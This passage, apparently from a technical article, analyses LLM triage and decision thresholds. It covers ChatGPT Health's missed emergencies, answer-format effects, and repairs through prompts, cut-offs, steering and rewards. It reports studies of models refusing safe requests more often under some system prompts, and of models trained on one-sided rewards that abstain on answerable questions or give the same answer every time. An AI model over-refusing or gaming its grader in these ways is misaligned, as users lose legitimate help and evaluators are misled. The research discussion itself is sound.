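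Even with objective findings, c at the lowest boundary was −0.73, so the cut point still looks too low. But at least 15 of the 22 remaining errors came from a single scenario, a young adult with rectal bleeding, so they are weak evidence of a general fault.

At the top boundary, objective findings lowered both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, as a higher threshold would. The small fall in the hit rate could easily be chance (p = 0.62). In the DKA scenario, ChatGPT Health missed none of 16 emergencies when it had only the symptoms and 5 of 16 when it also had blood results that confirmed the diagnosis. When explaining its advice in some of the missed cases, it called the patient's normal potassium and kidney results reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that normal values may have led the model to give less urgent advice.

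### A rate that rests on two patients

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, with miss rates of 94%, 81%, 31% and 0%. The 16 variants of each vignette describe the same medical problem, so the sample for estimating how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general is closer to four than to 64. A standard 95% confidence interval calculated from the four rates covers 0% to 100%.

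One reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper made a similar objection in the peer review file, noting that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that a model is not really tested 960 times if changing the patient's race or insurance hardly affects its answer. False reassurance and false alarms changed the answers to some vignettes with two acceptable levels, but none of the four factors had a significant effect on under-triage in vignettes with only one correct level.

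Adding the textbook emergencies would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The lower rate is no more general, because it depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers chose. They also ran the textbook cases more than two weeks after the main test, possibly on a different version of the product.

A graded score would have helped locate the cut points, but ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was of little use. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and among responses to the same vignette, it did not predict which were correct.

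### Separating the probability from the decision

Yamin and colleagues used the same cases to test whether a misplaced threshold could explain the missed emergencies. In one query, they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, and in a separate query, for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department. They tested six models at three reasoning settings each, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health.

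The main analysis compared the 64 emergency responses with 512 non-emergencies and left out 384 doubtful case variants, for which the physicians had accepted either C or D. At the highest reasoning setting, the probabilities from GPT-5-mini and three stronger models had AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. Easy comparisons probably raised these figures, because 288 of the 512 non-emergencies needed no more than a routine appointment. When Yamin and colleagues added the textbook cases and counted the doubtful cases as emergencies, the AUCs were between 0.88 and 0.94.

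Yamin and colleagues also used the probabilities to estimate the cost ratio implied by each model's decisions. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the decision to refer from the stated probability, then found the probability, p*, at which the model is equally likely to refer a patient or not. Like the radiologist's threshold earlier, p* implies a cost ratio, (1 − p*)/p*. For most models, a single ratio reproduced 80% to 100% of the decisions.

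The estimate treats the stated probabilities as accurate, but Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model starts referring patients when it states a 30% probability of an emergency, but 60% of the patients given that probability have one. The estimate would imply that the model treats a miss as 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, when the true frequency implies a ratio of only 0.67. The estimated ratio describes how the model's decisions relate to its stated probabilities, and is less informative about the harm those decisions would do.

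When models were not told how to weigh missed emergencies against needless visits, the recovered ratios varied widely between them, from a moderate to a strong priority on avoiding missed emergencies. By contrast, Yamin and colleagues place ChatGPT Health's published answers, with a hit rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%, near the end of the ROC curve where avoiding needless visits takes priority. They conclude that an implicit preference against referring too many people can explain much of the under-triage.

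### Where the preference explanation falls short

An adviser that prefers fewer referrals should move along its ROC curve, not below it. Under the equal-variance model, ChatGPT Health's rates imply a d′ of about 1.24. The lowest AUC in the main comparison, 0.95, corresponds to a d′ of 2.33. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, that d′ would give a hit rate of 85%. ChatGPT Health's actual hit rate was 37 percentage points lower.

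The prediction does not depend much on assuming equal variances. If emergencies varied half as much as other cases, or twice as much, the predicted hit rate would still be between 85% and 88%. Even without assuming normal distributions, the area under any ROC curve through ChatGPT Health's operating point is at most about 0.95. Reaching that limit would require every emergency it caught to rank above every non-emergency, and every emergency it missed to fall just below the threshold.

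ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies and sent about 50 of the 512 non-emergencies to the emergency department. If it had ranked patients with an AUC of 0.95 and missed those emergencies only because its threshold was too high, it would have sent about five non-emergencies there.

The implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm also depends on discrimination. At the benchmark's prevalence of one emergency to eight non-emergencies, an adviser with a d′ of 1.24 and ChatGPT Health's two rates acts as if a miss were 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. An adviser with a d′ of 2.33 that missed as many emergencies would act as if a miss were half as bad as a false alarm. A low hit rate therefore indicates a threshold set to reduce visits only if discrimination is good.

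The effect of stating the costs raises a further difficulty. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as costly as a needless visit, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in false alarms. Lowering a threshold can do this only if no non-emergencies score between the old threshold and the new one. That is possible with just four emergency vignettes, but the instruction may also have changed how the model reached its decision. It told the model to minimise the expected cost by considering the probabilities, which could make its decisions follow its own risk estimates more closely. (How well models follow stated costs in general is a matter for the next section.)

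Yamin and colleagues acknowledge the gap, writing that the threshold does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's performance. They suggest that the tool may not apply a single consistent trade-off. The gap is smaller on the expanded set of cases, where the tool caught 42% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 8%. An AUC of 0.88 predicts a hit rate of about 60% at that false-alarm rate. Yamin and colleagues also note that the version of ChatGPT Health in the original test is no longer available, and that OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or settings.

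It is also hard to call this a preference of the underlying model, because GPT-5-mini was among the models whose recovered defaults favoured avoiding missed emergencies. If ChatGPT Health leaned the other way, something in the product or the original prompt must have changed the threshold. The answer format is one possible cause, since Yamin and colleagues asked for yes or no, while the original test offered C as a compromise. Extra options can matter a great deal, as they did for the commercial model JEV on the tool-use benchmark When2Call.

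### Under-triage of 17%, 50% or 21%

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the answer format directly in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the title of their first version, from March 2026, they attributed the measured failure to the format and "not model capability". In the revised version, they weakened this to "not only model capability" and added a larger experiment.

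The original experiment included an asthma case that language models had written under a physician's direction. The researchers kept the medical content fixed and ran each model 25 times with a forced choice between four letters and 25 times with a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 forced-choice runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. With free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

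For the new experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the reference variant of each of the 60 vignettes from the *Nature Medicine* study, which describes a white man with no false reassurance or barrier to care. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. The first used the original prompt unchanged, and the second removed its answer instructions so that the model replied in prose. The other two used a version rewritten in a patient's own style, and the model answered in prose in one and with a single letter in the other. Two language models converted the prose answers into levels from A to D.

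Four vignettes had D as their only right answer. The table shows how many responses recommended the emergency department for those patients, and gives two counts where the judges disagreed.

| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient's style, prose | Patient's style, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA with objective findings | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
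| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with objective findings | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

In one experiment, requiring a letter answer caused misses on the first asthma case, while in the other it prevented misses on these four vignettes. Across all 60 vignettes, accuracy varied only from 79% to 84%.

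The misses in prose were milder than the rates suggest, because every one was scored C ("within 24–48 hours") rather than something less urgent. For the DKA patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scale has no level for "today", so a judge has to decide whether this advice is closer to C or to D ("now"). In the original wording, one judge scored one in six of the DKA answers as D, and the other scored five in six of the same answers as D. This difference comes entirely from the scoring.

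The difference between letters and prose is harder to interpret because each format produced a new response. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored, though they write elsewhere that identical advice scores as C in prose and D as a letter.

Their emergency figures also include only misses. Without each format's false-alarm rate at the same boundary, it is impossible to tell whether the prose format raised the threshold or weakened discrimination. Across all the vignettes, three-fifths of the prose answers made going to hospital depend on information the model did not have. Such an answer postpones the decision, and a test that stops after one message does not record what the model would have advised next.

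### The disputed asthma label

Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician with experience in emergency departments and remote triage review a sample of the prose answers. The physician did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, and rated 20 of the 23 sampled answers, which covered various vignettes, as safe. In a follow-up on 15 contested answers, the level the physician chose was within the benchmark's accepted range only six times.

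This is one clinician's opinion, from a small sample chosen to include difficult cases, and it goes against the judgement that three physicians agreed on after consulting guidelines. It still matters a great deal, because asthma accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses. The label also seems more secure for the version of the vignette that includes objective findings. In that version, the patient's oxygen level was 93–94%, and the patient could blow out air at only 62% of their usual best rate. Their carbon dioxide was also high, which Ramaswamy and colleagues read as a sign of impending respiratory failure. The other version has the same label but omits these measurements.

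The table recalculates ChatGPT Health's performance under different choices of emergencies. The false-alarm rate stays at about 10% throughout.

| Cases counted as emergencies | Emergencies caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and DKA, as published | 31 of 64 (48%) | 1.24 | +0.66 |
| The same, without symptoms-only asthma | 30 of 48 (63%) | 1.60 | +0.48 |
| DKA only | 27 of 32 (84%) | 2.29 | +0.14 |
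| Asthma, DKA and the textbook emergencies | 159 of 192 (83%) | 2.23 | +0.17 |

In the last two rows, the tool is close to the d′ of 2.33 that corresponds to an AUC of 0.95, and most of its apparent reluctance has gone. The diagnosis for ChatGPT Health as a whole therefore depends on one asthma patient. (The AUCs of the other models would change too if the asthma label did, so this is only a rough comparison.)

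### Looking for the format effect inside a model

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated where inside three small open models the answer format takes effect. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish the 28 vignettes for which D was acceptable from the other 32. On activity from the patient's description, the probe's AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00, whether the prompt asked for a letter or for prose. On activity from just before the answer, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88 in two Gemma models and near 0.5, or chance, in Qwen3-8B.

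This could mean that the models detect urgency while reading but use that information poorly when answering. Tests of their answers would then show poor discrimination, although more medical knowledge might not fix it. ChatGPT Health's position below GPT-5-mini's ROC curve is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has examined the product's internal activity.

The evidence has several weaknesses. These models process text from left to right, and the two prompts were identical until the answer instructions, so activity over the description was bound to be similar. The probe's measured accuracy may also be inflated. Each scenario has two versions with the same label, and the researchers left out only one vignette at a time, so the probe had usually been trained on the other version of the scenario it was tested on. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. When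 the researchers altered format-related activity in the smallest model, at most two of its 60 answers changed.

The models' answers give more direct evidence of shifting cut points. The smallest Gemma model was right on 55% of vignettes when it answered with a letter and 72% when it answered in prose. In 14 cases, only the prose answer was right, and each time the model had chosen the letter B when the right level was C. But changing which letter stood for which recommendation raised its accuracy with letters to 70%, so much of its apparent reluctance to choose C came from how the letters were assigned. The larger Gemma model did 10 percentage points worse in prose than with letters.

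### Dividing up the misses

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a system for physicians that searches medical literature before answering. It missed 12.5% of emergencies and gave overly urgent advice to 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home. It also declined to choose a level in 65 responses, all to patients with less urgent problems and no objective findings.

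Combining this result with the six models' answers to the original prompt shows which of ChatGPT Health's misses were unusual.

| System | Emergencies missed, with objective findings | Emergencies missed, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 18 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| OpenEvidence | 0 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Six models tested by Fraile Navarro and colleagues | 0 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

All 15 of ChatGPT Health's misses without objective findings involved the asthma patient. The six models also missed that patient in eight of 12 responses, and the reviewing physician disputed the label, so these 15 misses are weak evidence of a fault particular to ChatGPT Health.

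The 18 misses with objective findings are harder to excuse. The other systems received the same medical facts and also had to answer with a letter, yet they missed none of those emergencies. The required format can't be a sufficient explanation, although it may have affected ChatGPT Health more than the others, since the format's effect varies so much between models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' comparison is also limited to the reference variants. They note that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in those variants, but this understates its problem, because its correct answer on symptoms-only asthma there was its only success in 16 attempts at that case.

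A high threshold probably contributed to the 18 misses. When the physicians accepted either C or D, ChatGPT Health chose C 73% of the time, as it would with a high threshold for D. But it also sent the patient with facial weakness to the emergency department far more often than the asthma patient with failing breathing. A lower threshold would have caught more of the missed emergencies, but it would also have sent even more patients like the one with facial weakness to the emergency department. At least part of the problem was therefore how ChatGPT Health weighed the evidence. The available answers aren't enough to measure that part. Measuring it would require many more kinds of emergency, along with probabilities and decisions from the same product under the same prompt.

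## Correcting a misplaced threshold

When a model separates cases well but recommends action too readily or too reluctantly, its developer can reword the prompt, apply a cut-off to the model's scores, alter its internal activity or retrain it. A good repair changes how much evidence the model needs and leaves its discrimination alone. The deeper repairs cost more and are harder to undo, and they don't always place the threshold more accurately than the lighter ones. (Relabelling a chatbot's urgency levels, covered earlier, is also a light repair. Changing the temperature is a poor one, because it can change the ROC curve too.)

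### Rewording the system prompt

The easiest change is to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested how these instructions affect refusals in 13 models. It used 72 prompts, covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, at three levels of clarity with three wordings each. The vague prompts only named the priority ("Avoid helping with unsafe requests"), the explicit ones gave conditions for applying it, and the most detailed ones added what to do in doubtful cases.

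A hit is the refusal of an unsafe request, and a false alarm is the refusal of a safe one. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. The table gives partial η², the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Threshold (c) | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Which family of prompts | 0.286 | 0.080 |
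| How clear the prompt is | 0.188 | 0.014 |

The prompts mainly moved the threshold. All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts that stressed refusing, where c averaged 0.30, than under those that stressed answering, where it averaged 0.55. At the average d′ of 2.37, a model would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the first threshold, and 74% and 4% with the second. This adjustment is useful but small, and the choice of model mattered much more.

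Average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for the most detailed, while d′ barely changed. A developer who adds detail to make a prompt more precise may therefore also make the model refuse more, perhaps without expecting to.

The evidence is much weaker for the strongest models. Because of the expense, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt, while the ten open models answered 850. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe. The main result holds without those three models, since the prompt family's partial η² among the other ten is 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d′.

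The scoring also counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse. Prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of replies that asked a clarifying question from 32% to 47%. If a prompt leads a model to redirect a dangerous request instead of flatly refusing it, the model's measured threshold for refusing rises, even though the user gets nothing harmful. The automated labels for these replies are also uncertain, since they matched a human rater's on only 69% of 105 replies from the frontier models, and most disagreements involved safe alternatives.

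### Stating what the errors cost

A prompt can also state the cost ratio. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues gave each model seven ratios of the cost of a missed emergency to the cost of a needless visit, from 1:100 to 100:1. They then compared each stated ratio with the one they inferred from the model's decisions.

GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the request closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning setting but not far enough, especially at extreme cost ratios such as 1:10 and 100:1. Giving the models the equivalent break-even probability instead, such as 9% for a ratio of 10:1, produced similar results.

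A model that follows instructions perfectly can still use the wrong threshold if its stated probabilities are poorly calibrated, as most of these models' were. Suppose a hospital considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, so it should refer patients whose actual chance of an emergency is above about 9%. If only 9% of the patients to whom the model gives a 30% chance actually have an emergency, a model that refers everyone above a stated 9% will refer far too many people.

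Small models can fail to follow a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a given threshold. Raising this threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but their abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points.

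Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstentions by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who tried only one threshold could easily have mistaken the high abstention rate for a response to the threshold.

Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Larger models do better, but not reliably well. In a case study Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, yet at 75% and 90% all of them scored worse than a model that never answers.

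### Applying the cut-off outside the model

If a model ranks cases well but doesn't apply costs reliably, a service can ask it only for a probability and use ordinary software to make the decision. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital review a modest sample of local cases, choose a cost ratio, and find the cut-off on the model's stated probabilities that gives the lowest total cost. In the example above, that cut-off would be about 30%. Decisions based on it would be right for the hospital's costs even though the probabilities would still be wrong.

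With a model that follows instructions, the hospital could get the same result by telling it that a miss is only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, because (1 − 0.3)/0.3 is about 2.3. Yamin and colleagues also mention this option. It seems less attractive than a cut-off in software, because the prompt would state a ratio that nobody at the hospital believes, and a software cut-off is easier to check.

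A fixed cut-off works only while the model's ranking stays informative and a given stated probability keeps the same meaning. An update to the model or a change in the mix of patients could break either condition. Yamin and colleagues chose and scored their cut-offs on the same cases, and the emergencies in their main analysis came from four vignettes. Their results show what a cut-off could achieve on those cases, but provide little evidence of how it would perform on new patients.

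Moon's experiment shows how a threshold can fail on new questions. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, took the probability of "correct" as a score, and recalibrated that score using questions with known answers. One guaranteed advantage of an external threshold on this score is that raising it can never make the system answer more questions. When Moon recalibrated on the test questions themselves, the external threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%, though not clearly at 75%. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the external threshold did worse than the prompt at 75%.

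This repair requires an extra query for each case and a set of reviewed cases. The service must also make sure the written advice matches the software's decision, so that patients don't read a reassuring paragraph above an instruction to go to hospital.

### Steering a model's internal activity

Dong and colleagues, who built the FLIPACT test of tool use, moved thresholds by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They recorded each model's activity about 60% of the way through its layers as it read the FLIPACT questions. They fitted a simple classifier to this activity to predict whether the model would answer Yes or No, without using the correct answers. The classifier's weights define a direction from No to Yes, and adding a larger multiple of it pushes the model harder towards Yes.

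The table shows the effect on 600 questions from the tool-use benchmark When2Call, half of which need a tool. For each model, Dong and colleagues chose the strength that moved c furthest towards action while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value.

| Model | Share of questions with a tool call | c | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 |
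| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 50% | +0.10 → +0.01 | +0.5 |
| gemma-2-9b | 24% → 29% | +0.78 → +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% → 55% | +0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 |
| phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 |

Mistral-Small-24B ended up closer to the midpoint, which should have raised its accuracy, but its accuracy fell. Steering probably reduced its discrimination somewhat, and the selection rule allowed such a loss. The method is also unreliable across models. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards action, but only four also passed checks such as moving much further than under random patterns of the same size. The direction also depends on the question's wording. In three of the four models compared, the direction that Dong and colleagues found with a reversed question was almost unrelated to the original one.

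Pushing every model towards action was a bad policy. Across five models and five benchmarks, it lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs and clearly raised it in only two. In many pairs, the model was already too ready to act, so the push made its misplaced threshold worse.

Dong and colleagues then used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to decide whether to steer the model and, if so, in which direction and how strongly. Five model-benchmark pairs clearly improved and only one got worse, although the test for an improvement was stricter than the test for a loss. In the pair that got worse, Mistral-Small-24B on When2Call, steering reduced d′ by 17%.

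Fifty examples are enough to detect a large threshold error but not a small one. With 25 positive and 25 negative cases and a d′ of 1, the 95% margin on c is about ±0.36. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that, for pairs whose true c was at least 0.3 from zero, every push the method made using fifty examples was in the right direction. Their method aims for a c of zero, which suits balanced accuracy but may not suit a hospital's prevalence or the weight it gives to each kind of error.

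If a single token states the decision, such as "Yes" or an option letter, the developer can instead add a constant to that token's score. This simpler repair worked just as well as steering. With the constant chosen from the same fifty examples, it clearly improved five of 20 pairs and made none worse. Steering therefore seems worth the extra effort mainly for free-text replies, where no single token states the decision. Both methods need access to the model's internals or token scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

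### Distilling the shift into the weights

Steering has to run every time someone uses the model. To make the shift permanent, Dong and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. They trained the unsteered model (the student) to match the next-token probabilities of a steered copy (the teacher) on half of the FLIPACT questions, then tested the student on the other half.

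| Model | Crossing point τ (threshold) | Slope a (discrimination) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 → −2.11 | 0.47 → 0.55 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 → +0.86 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 → +0.30 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.59 → 0.61 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 → +0.19 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

All four thresholds moved towards action, but Qwen3-8B's moved too far, taking the model from favouring action too little to favouring it too much. Distilling from a copy steered in a random direction moved the threshold at most a fifth as far.

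None of the slopes changed significantly, but that doesn't prove discrimination stayed the same. For Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, the data rule out a change of more than 0.12. A larger change remains possible for the other two models, and Mistral-Small-24B's slope fell by 0.17. The AUC gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on the threshold. On five other benchmarks, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value for every model.

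The shift carried over to other tasks, but its size depended on the answer format. The change in c was 0.55 to 1.97 on QuestBench, where the model answers Yes or No, but 0.04 to 0.07 on When2Call, where it chooses among four replies. Much of what the students learned was a preference for the word "Yes". The share of actions Qwen3-8B approved rose by 30 percentage points under the original wording but fell by 11 points when the question was reversed so that Yes meant not acting.

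To see whether anything besides a preference for "Yes" carried over, Dong and colleagues trained two more students from teachers that only favoured "Yes". On the two benchmarks without a Yes answer, these students' thresholds moved less than those of the students with steered teachers, so some broader readiness to act transferred. But the difference in c was less than 0.1, so a chatbot that writes its triage advice in prose might hardly change.

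A permanent shift can also hurt performance on tasks where the threshold was already low enough. On the benchmark When2Tool, Mistral-Small-24B was already calling a tool for nearly every question that needed one, so distillation could only add false alarms. The model's balanced accuracy fell by about ten points.

### How rewards set the threshold

Developers can also set a threshold through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose the grader of a triage chatbot awards a points for a hit and r for a correct rejection, and deducts m for a miss and f for a false alarm. For a caller whose probability of an emergency is p, the expected scores are

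hospital: p·a − (1 − p)·f

wait: (1 − p)·r − p·m.

Recommending hospital scores higher when

p > (f + r) / (a + m + f + r).

A model that maximises its score will therefore learn this threshold, whether or not anyone intended it.

| Grader | Threshold the model should learn |
|---|---|
| One point for every right decision | 50% |
| A miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 | 9% |
| The same, plus 5 points for every correct "wait" | 38% |
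| Only misses cost anything | 0% (send everybody) |
| Only false alarms cost anything | 100% (send nobody) |

Scoring by plain accuracy treats a missed emergency as no worse than a needless visit. A bonus for right answers shifts the threshold as much as an equal penalty for wrong ones, so a reward for reassuring healthy people can cancel out a penalty for missed emergencies.

If the grader penalises only one kind of error, the model can avoid every penalty by always giving the same answer. Grading could easily become one-sided by accident, for example if a hospital records every missed emergency but never follows up needless visits. *Abstain-R1* (2026) shows the effect in a model trained to abstain from unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model abstained much more often, and its accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. A penalty of 0.5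 reduced the problem and a penalty of 1 reduced it further, while performance on unanswerable questions stayed strong.

The mix of training cases also affects the threshold the chatbot learns. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and 2% of callers have an emergency. By the formula from the section on costs, the chatbot should recommend hospital when the evidence is at least 4.9 times as probable in an emergency as in a minor complaint. If half the training cases are emergencies and the grader penalizes a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the chatbot will learn a threshold of 0.1 instead. To teach it 4.9 on that balanced set, the grader would have to penalize a false alarm 4.9 times as heavily as a miss.

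### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to factual questions, where the action is to answer and the alternative is to say "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a wild guess might earn a point, so the best threshold is zero and the model should always answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

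To put the threshold at t, they propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability q, answering then has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is greater than t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. Kalai and colleagues also want the test instructions to state the threshold. Without this, a cautious model and a bold one could each be best under a different penalty, and neither could know which penalty applied.

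Developers don't always choose the threshold deliberately. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common reward, 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, fixes the threshold at 50%. It proposes a reward for abstaining that varies from 1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on questions it always gets right, and is zero on questions it gets right half the time. If the rewards for answering stay the same, this strengthens the incentive to abstain below 50% and to answer above it, but the threshold doesn't move because both options still have the same expected reward at 50%.

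Penalizing both kinds of error equally is also a choice. *When2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide when to speak up in a group conversation. Training that treated interruptions and missed contributions equally made the models too reluctant to speak, so the researchers used reinforcement learning with unequal penalties to correct this.

*CRS-Triage* (2026) varied the penalty for under-triage relative to over-triage in a system trained on emergency department records. As the formula predicts, raising this ratio reduced under-triage and increased over-triage. The researchers chose a ratio of 3 as a practical compromise between the two errors and overall classification performance. That is a weak reason for a medical threshold, because the ratio should reflect how much each error harms patients rather than its effect on overall performance.

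### When training misses the intended threshold

The formula describes a model that maximises its expected score on each question, but real training often doesn't produce such a model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on problems with numerical answers, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model initially got about 70% of the problems right, so always answering would break even at a penalty of 2.34.

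The penalty mostly turned answering on or off across all problems, rather than making the model abstain only on those it was likely to get wrong. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model should have answered only problems it had at least a 75% chance of solving. But its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps, and it kept answering almost everything. On new problems, it abstained on 11% of those it had often failed before training and on 1% of the rest. At four times the break-even penalty, answering required 90% accuracy, which the model never reached, and it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

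*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) explains how a model can get stuck answering almost nothing. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 9. Answering everything scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2.0, so training may make all answers rarer, even on questions the model gets right 95% of the time, where answering is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or +0.5. Once the model seldom answers, there are few good answers left to reward, so the training signal that could bring them back fades. Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this also fades when answers become rare. The model can eventually recover, but it takes an extremely long time.

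A developer who raises a penalty should measure both error rates during training instead of assuming the model has learned the intended threshold.

### Training a model to follow stated costs

A fixed penalty sets one threshold, so a hospital that weighs errors differently would need a different model. Earlier researchers tried to avoid this by putting a confidence target in the prompt and varying the penalty to match, but their model behaved the same at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces much of this failure to a detail of GRPO, a widely used training method.

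GRPO samples several replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight replies are wrong and four say "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so wrong replies get −1 and abstentions get +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again −1 and +1. The size of the penalty therefore affects the normalized rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups were rare.

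The same arithmetic suggests a serious problem for yes-or-no triage. Each case has one right decision, so replies to it can earn only two rewards, unless the grader also scores something else. Dividing by the standard deviation would then remove the cost ratio from every group, so a developer could raise the penalty for missed emergencies tenfold with little effect.

He and colleagues left out the division. They also scaled down all the rewards at high targets to stop very large penalties from dominating the training. This doesn't move the break-even point, because every reward for a given target is multiplied by the same positive number. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target.

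Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) used worked examples instead of rewards in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They tested six small models on decisions such as whether to offer a student extra support, given the costs of unnecessary support and of failing to prevent a dropout. They first asked each model for the probability of the event without mentioning costs. They then calculated which decision followed from that probability and the stated costs, and trained the model to give both the probability and the decision. Because the examples never included the actual outcomes, the training taught the models to apply costs but did not teach them to predict better.

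Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' direct decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning costs also changed the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. Training reduced both faults in every model. The improvement in decisions carried over almost fully to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing costs. When costs were described in a way not used in training, such as a bet instead of a penalty, 16% to 43% of direct decisions still contradicted the stated probability.

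Training matters less for models that can reason through the calculation. Three of the larger models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions when the prompt asked them to work step by step. Training cut this rate to below 2% for familiar descriptions of costs, but two of the three did worse on unfamiliar ones than before training. A developer with a capable model could reasonably start with the prompt and test whether the model follows it.

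Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also trained models to notice when the prompt left out one or both costs. Without training, the models that answered directly were right about which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, they were right in at least 85%, and the best model in 99.7%. A triage service could use such a model to ask for any missing cost before giving advice.

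## Correcting poor discrimination

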